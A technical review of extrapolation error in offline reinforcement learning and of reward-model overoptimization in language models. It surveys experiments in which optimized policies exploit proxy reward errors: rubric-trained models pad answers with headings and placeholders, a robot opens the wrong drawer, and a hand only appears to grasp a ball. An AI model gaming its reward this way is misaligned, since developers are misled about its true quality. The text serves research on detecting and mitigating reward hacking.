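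Suppose the true reward for a motor force $a$ is $2a - a^2$, which peaks at $a = 1$, and the recorded data cover forces from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, the reward is still rising with a slope of 0.4. A network that continues this slope predicts a reward of 1.44 for a force of 2, where the true reward is 0, and ranks the largest possible force as the best. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, saw this pattern in robot-control tasks, where the actions with the highest predicted values always moved to the edge of the allowed range when the policy was unconstrained.

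Classifiers have a similar problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that scaling up almost any input far enough brings a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof requires inputs of unlimited size, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Many language models use a smoother unit called GELU, which does not remove the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained 15 small GELU networks on the function $x^2$, and the predictions of 14 grew without limit in both directions.

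There is also evidence that unfamiliar inputs can move predictions towards a safe average guess. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets, one of them text. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. The signal from an unfamiliar input weakened in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output.

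Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by limiting the claim of unlimited growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers (layers that keep internal signals at a fixed scale). Reward models built from language models usually have such layers, so their scores may be less extreme. A constant prediction would still overrate a bad response by giving it an average score. Kang and colleagues also found that the pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, meaning inputs constructed to fool a network. Training a policy against a reward model can find similar inputs, because it searches for the responses that score highest.

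In all of these cases, the output is a single number that doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so a value of 50 based on a thousand similar examples looks the same as one based on none. Comparing the outputs of several separately trained models can give some warning that an estimate has little data behind it.

### Choosing the highest estimate

The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated. If it chose at random, positive and negative extrapolation errors might cancel out. Suppose there are ten unseen actions, each with a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.54 on average. With a hundred such actions, it will be about 2.5. If the robot also has a familiar action with a known value of 1, there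 is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten unseen actions has a higher estimate.

*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) explains that this bias arises even if every estimate is right on average, and that it grows with the spread of the errors. Errors vary most for unseen actions, so those actions are especially likely to have the highest estimate. The same bias affects other kinds of decisions. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls it the "optimizer's curse", and *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it in randomized experiments, where the measured result of the winning treatment tends to overstate its future performance.

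In robot control, the inflated estimate then becomes part of the next training target. Yue and colleagues trace the divergence to how a network generalizes between similar actions. Suppose an update raises the value of a recorded action by 1 and also raises the value of the policy's next action by 1.2. The target then rises by 0.99 × 1.2 ≈ 1.19, so the prediction is further from its target than before. In one run, the researchers used steps 450 to 500 to predict that training would break down at step 605, and it did. Adding layer normalization to the value network prevented the divergence without restricting the policy.

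### Keeping the policy near the data

Importance weights would not have corrected the Hopper estimates, because every weight would be zero. DDPG's policy picks a single action from a continuous range, and the chance that a recorded action matches it exactly is zero.

Fujimoto and colleagues instead restrict the policy to actions that the data can support. They prove that if outcomes are not random, a policy that takes only recorded actions in recorded situations can be evaluated without extrapolation error. Their algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), approximates this in continuous settings:

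1. A generative model learns which actions are typical of each situation in the recording and proposes ten of them.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range to raise its predicted value.
3. The policy takes the adjusted action with the highest predicted value.

BCQ computes its training target from two value networks, giving a weight of 0.75 to the lower estimate and 0.25 to the higher. This lowers the value of actions on which the networks disagree, relative to their average estimate. For example, estimates of 4 and 10 combine to 5.5, whereas two estimates of 7 combine to 7.

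BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data in every task, and its value estimates remained stable. It also outperformed the other algorithms in every task except imitation of an expert, where copying the recorded actions worked best. In another test, the researchers recorded 100,000 steps from an expert but replaced 30% of its actions with random ones and added noise to the rest. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert. When the researchers loosened BCQ's constraint in the imitation task by allowing larger adjustments to the proposed actions, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable. On another simulated robot, small changes to BCQ's settings sometimes made its value estimates unstable.

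According to *SMAC* (2026), most current methods keep the policy close to the data, keep unseen actions out of the training targets, or deliberately lower the predicted values of unseen actions. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) avoid unseen actions during training by estimating the value of the policy that collected the data. They choose the highest-valued actions only when they deploy the agent, so overestimates cannot build up through repeated improvement. Choosing actions at deployment still relies on extrapolation, so they also train the network to rank recorded actions from successful episodes above the alternatives.

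Strictly avoiding unseen actions also has drawbacks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that limited extrapolation can help when the algorithm controls it properly. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that performance often depends less on the accuracy of the values than on how the algorithm turns them into a policy and how well that policy handles new situations. Researchers are still working on extrapolation error. For example, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using actions with low uncertainty in the training targets.

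### What carries over to reward models

A reward model that scores whole responses learns from human judgments, not from its own predictions, so its errors do not build up over steps and its scores do not diverge during training as the Hopper value estimates did. It also does not predict the next situation, so it cannot have model bias in the sense of wrong frequencies for that situation.

Absent data and training mismatch also affect reward models, because the comparisons they are trained on cover only responses from earlier models. Ostrovski and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the reward-model case. They gave the active and passive agents the same targets, and the passive agent still failed.

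Maximization also carries over to language models. *VGAS* (2026) treats BCQ as an example of best-of-n selection and applies the idea to robots that follow written instructions. In language models, best-of-n selection means sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. Sampling from a model close to the training data limits how unfamiliar the responses can be, but the selection still favours those that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose to BCQ's constraint, and experiments with language models have measured how far a policy can move before true quality falls.

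The largest practical difference is between a reward model that developers keep updating and one they freeze. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) found extrapolation error even in robots that collected their own data, but there, limiting the value estimates to the range seen in the data was enough until new experience corrected them. A frozen reward model gets no such correction. If it overrates a kind of response, training makes that response more common, and the score stays high however often the policy produces it. To correct the error, developers have to collect human judgments of the new responses and retrain the reward model on them.

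## Optimizing a language model against a learned reward model

When developers optimize a language model against a frozen reward model, the language model's true quality rises at first, then falls while its score from the reward model keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call overoptimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers still study overoptimization using versions of the paper's design.

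### The 2022 experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the reward model's scores determined which response in each pair was labeled better. This gave 100,000 comparisons. They held out 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

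They then optimized the language model against each proxy by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, and the main policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a true score of 0.55. Results for single prompts vary irregularly like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

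### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The researchers plotted true quality against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$. For one prompt, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and large if the new policy often gives responses that the old one rarely gave. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the target policy is 1.87 nats from the logging policy, mainly because it gives C 30 times as often. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of its square root, $d$.

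For best-of-n sampling they calculated the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. If a model has only two responses, each with probability 50%, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when every response has a probability far below 1/n, as is usual for long text.

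### The two curves and their peaks

Let $R$ be the gain in true score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the true score. The formulas that fitted the data were

$$R_{\rm bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\rm RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$, which governs the initial rise, and $\beta$, which governs the decline.

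True quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a gain of $\beta d$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

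An illustrative case for best-of-n has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and a proxy score that rises by 1.5 for each unit of $d$.

| $d$ | KL (nats) | n | Proxy gain | True gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 6.0 | 0.00 | 6.00 |

A developer would get the best result with 147 samples per prompt. Using 22,000 would do no better than using 6, although the proxy would show three times the gain.

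Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted their later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no simple formula that fit the proxy's own score well, though the score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. The reinforcement-learning formula must be wrong very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

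The true score peaked higher and declined less afterward when the proxy was larger. With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher true score, but four passes over the same comparisons gave the same score as one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

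The KL penalty did not change the true score at any given divergence. It made the policy stop sooner, so it worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and true scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Divergence is also a poor way to compare training methods. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it.

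### The gap as the direct method's bias

The proxy curve is the direct method's estimate of the optimized policy's value, so its gap from the true curve is the direct method's bias. The starting policy generated the responses in the training comparisons, so $d$ measures how far the optimized policy is from the reward model's training data. In the table, the bias is $0.5d + 0.25d^2$, which grows more than proportionally with $d$.

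Held-out comparisons also come from the starting policy, so they measure the reward model's error where $d$ is zero. They are still of some use. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. But a developer can't determine from the held-out loss how large the bias is for a particular optimized policy.

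A doubly robust correction based on the starting policy's responses would soon have too small an effective sample size as optimization increases. Best-of-n gives a response at quantile $u$ of the proxy score an importance weight of $n u^{n-1}$. The average squared weight is $n^2/(2n-1)$, so the effective sample size is about $2/n$ times the number of labelled responses. With 10,000 trusted labels, it would be about 136 at n = 147 and less than one at n = 60,000.

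### Why noise alone does not explain the decline

Some of the gap would exist even if the reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with an average of zero, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Among responses with a proxy score of $\hat x$, the average true score is

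$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=\hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has the same variance as true quality, half of each gain in proxy score is real. If the noise has a quarter of the variance, 80% is real. Picking the highest estimate causes the same overestimation in robot control. A developer could correct for it by multiplying each predicted gain by the fraction that is real.

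In this model, true quality always rises with the proxy score, but in the experiment it fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the errors depend on the response, and they favour the second explanation. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model might learn that longer is always better, and optimization would then push the policy to lengths where this is false. The errors would be larger in the region that optimization reaches than in the one the data cover.

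Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed when the other explanation is possible. They prove that if the noise is independent and light-tailed, so that extreme values are very rare, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. If the noise is heavy-tailed, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns true quality to its starting level, because nearly every top score is then due to an extreme error. A KL limit gives little protection in that case. For example, if one response in ten million has an erroneous score of 1,000,000, a policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 times gains about 10 points of average reward while adding less than 0.0001 nats of KL divergence.

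Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. When they searched for adversarial text, they found only modest rewards, on sequences so improbable that using them would require a large divergence. They did not test the proxies from 2022, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Still, their results make it more likely that the decline was caused by errors that depend on the response. They also think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

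### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. In their model, the true scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy can gain more than

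$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term limits how strongly the policy can favour good responses. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average, so the gain from knowing more responses grows slowly. The divergence limit should therefore grow with $\log(pM)$, which means ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. If every response suited every prompt, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the bound on the gain by only about 24%.

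To test this, they treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gain in true reward for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The two logarithmic forms therefore fit the smallest proxy's results almost equally well, but the predicted form fit the larger proxies' results better. The general pattern held when they added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels. The theory doesn't give a usable divergence limit in nats, because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts.

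These comparisons all came from the reference policy. Developers can also retrain the reward model on responses from the current policy as it changes. If the policy covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the formula of Gao and colleagues gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

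Four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$ to the true gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it must fail for very large $k$ because it predicts unlimited improvement. The formula also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so retraining would not reduce the part of the gap they attribute to noise.

Another option is to choose more carefully, before optimization, which outputs to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that occasionally gives a bad output that the judge overrates, like response C in the earlier example.

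Envelope sampling corrects a judge with labeled outputs from a model already optimized against it, giving extra weight to the rare ones. Suppose bad outputs make up 1% of the total, there are 1,000 different ones, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. The theorem presented with the method implies that even 180,000 labels on randomly drawn outputs will very probably leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. With envelope sampling, about 20,000 labels are enough. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, models exploited the judge's errors less after it was corrected with these outputs, but not after it was corrected with the original model's outputs. The method assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge are both fairly close to the original judge, which developers usually can't verify.

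### Rubric scores from AI judges

Many developers now train on rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. A bias that is the same for every response is harmless because it doesn't change their ranking. Problems arise when the policy can raise the bias by changing its responses.

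Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 new prompts with physician-written rubrics. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a separate run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

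A fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. At step 600 of the science run, the two judges disagreed on 43.5% of all criteria. In nearly all of these disagreements, the training judge credited a criterion that the stronger judge rejected. The reverse happened for only 0.1% of criteria. By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

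The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion counts toward the reward every time. Leaving out about half raised the average score given by the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Nearly all of these results come from a single training run per setting.

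Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit in the policy's answers and counted how many a panel of three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only one of two requirements.

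The difference also appeared on a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. But the stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubrics. AI judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. used the same weak judge and rubric collection, so their results are not fully independent.

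### Checking against people and physical outcomes

The main weakness of this evidence is that the "true" reward usually comes from another model. In the 2022 experiment, the proxies and the "true" reward model had the same architecture, so they may have shared errors that did not show up in the measured gap between their scores. The experiment also did not measure any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. In the experiments with rubrics, some of the apparent decline could come from the stronger judge, if its errors change with the policy's style. Mahmoud and colleagues partly address this by showing that their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

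Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the same rise and fall with human judgments in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had people compare the results at different strengths of optimization. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization people's preference for them fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. Human labels are also noisy; the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

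In robot tasks, researchers can measure the true outcome without human judgment or a learned model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. They determined the real outcome from the simulator's record of every drawer's position. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

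Unlike in the 2022 pattern, true success kept rising, so a developer watching only the success rate would have seen no problem. The average Robometer score was also misleading. It rose by 0.137 for the policies trained on Robometer and by 0.062 for those trained on task completion, so the direct method would have favoured the Robometer-trained policies, which opened the wrong drawer more often.

Robometer's overall accuracy also hid the error. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54%. Wrong-drawer failures were about a sixth of all failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily distinguished these from successes.

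The KL-penalized objective explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

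The wrong-drawer failure was common before training, unlike a response missing from the data, so developers could have found the problem by labelling and scoring the starting policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict the results of nine sets of training runs, seven of them in advance, and all nine predictions were correct. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that Robometer would reward stacking the wrong block in one of three arrangements. Training raised that failure from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they identified and eliminated it in the other two.

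They also found a fix for training in simulation that needs no labels. After each attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer, so the robot got no reward for moving the wrong drawer. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points, but the change in wrong-drawer failures was too small to distinguish from zero.

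## Reward model ensembles as a warning of extrapolation

A single reward model's score doesn't show whether the model is extrapolating, so researchers have tried training several models and comparing their scores. The models in such an ensemble are usually trained on the same comparisons but start from different random weights. This training makes them score familiar responses similarly, but their scores for unfamiliar ones may differ, so the spread can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

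*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic because they lower a response's reward when the models disagree about it. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance.

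Suppose three reward models score responses B and C from the earlier example, whose true rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. The table shows two possible sets of scores for C.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C, if two models overrate it | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| C, if all three overrate it | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

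If two of the three models overrate C, C has a higher mean score than B, but both pessimistic rules rank B first. If all three overrate C, every rule ranks C first. The standard deviation of C's scores is then only 0.04, although each score is at least 0.65 too high.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the rules from a single formula, $-\tau \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\tau}]$, where the average is over the possible rewards $r$ of a response. The formula gives the mean when $\tau$ is very large and the minimum when $\tau$ is close to zero. If the possible rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. For other distributions, that expression is only an approximation and can be too pessimistic. With $\tau = 0.08$ and scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, the exact formula gives 0.39, but the approximation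 gives 0.20, which is below all three scores. Variance estimates from a small ensemble are also poor. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the variance.

### Early results

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 overoptimization experiment with ensembles of five reward models and reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, true quality did not decline under either pessimistic rule, but it did when the ensemble's scores were averaged. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules prevented the decline when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality. However, the labels came from a larger reward model, and all five ensemble members started from the same pretrained language model.

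Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already reported weaker results. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its errors was at most 0.36. Using disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label was no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

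### The "Helping or Herding?" experiment

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and sample of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning each model five times gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

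They also had to make the models' scores comparable. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point for each prompt arbitrary, so the minimum of several models' scores would otherwise be meaningless. For the two tasks that used comparisons, they added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

The largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several new summaries and scored that summary with the other models.

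| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose from 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher than a single random summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave 89% of that gain, and those from other runs gave 76%. The true gain could be smaller still, because all the models learned from the same comparisons and may share errors. The gap between the choosing model's estimate and the others' did not disappear in larger models.

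Ensembles improved the results. When the best of 64 summaries was selected by a single reward model, a larger reward model scored it above the unoptimized policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when the summary was selected by the mean score of five models with the same pretraining, and to 90.0% with five separately pretrained models. Using the minimum score of those separately pretrained models gave 88.3%, so extra pessimism did not help here. In reinforcement learning, which moved the policy further, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles.

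The researchers also found five changes in the trained models' outputs that the separately pretrained ensembles did not prevent. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post, although preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less useful. The assistant used lists in about half its answers, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Training on each member separately also lengthened the Reddit summaries and shortened the news summaries, and three of the five members raised the assistant's use of lists to about half its answers.

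### Why agreement is weak evidence

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. The paper compares this to a lack of overlap, because the training data do not contain the cases that would distinguish the models. An ensemble samples only a few of the functions that fit the data, and its members may extrapolate in the same way because they share an architecture, a training method and often a pretrained model.

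The earlier motor-force example shows how this happens. Five networks that extend the reward curve beyond the data as a straight line, with slopes between 0.35 and 0.45, would predict rewards between 1.38 and 1.50 for a force of 2. The predictions differ by at most 0.12, but the true reward is 0. Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, and optimization moves the policy to regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

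Pretraining can also determine which values a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training but did not close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama could therefore all score "freedom" highly because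 of their shared pretraining, even if the human comparisons gave little support for that answer.

### The limit on averaging

Suppose $k$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between the errors of any two is $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right).$$

As $k$ grows, the variance falls towards a limit of $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. The ensemble reduces variance as much as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent models would, and this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$ if the correlation is positive.

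A panel of AI judges can be worth far fewer independent judges than it contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Some of the correlation arises because certain items are hard for every judge, but on this dataset difficulty explained less than 14% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting.

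*SynthAVE* (2026) similarly reports that 21 judge configurations checking product labels for online shops were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family provided more information than adding a new prompt for an existing judge.

### Shared errors under optimization

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each model's error into a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u_j$ specific to model $j$. If the parts are independent, then

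$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for one response. The shared error affects the average but not the disagreement. Consider five models whose errors have a variance of 1. If half of that variance is shared, the average has an error variance of 0.6 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. If none is shared, the average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.2, yet the expected disagreement rises to 0.8.

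They also prove that the shared error cannot be determined from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were 0.3 higher and every model's error were 0.3 lower, all the scores would be the same. Measuring the shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as trusted labels, or further assumptions about the errors.

Their main theorem concerns choosing the highest-scoring response from $K$ candidates. It assumes that the models' scores are on a common scale and that their errors, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice, average zero for each prompt and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If $v$ is the variance parameter that bounds the tails of the average error, the expected overestimate of the chosen response's quality, apart from the constant, is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is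 at most twice that. For 64 candidates and normal errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between models, the limit on the overestimate is 2.9 for one model, 2.2 for five and 2.0 for an unlimited number.

The theorem also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the assumptions about errors hold throughout the search. Reinforcement learning can violate these assumptions by moving the policy to responses on which the errors are larger.

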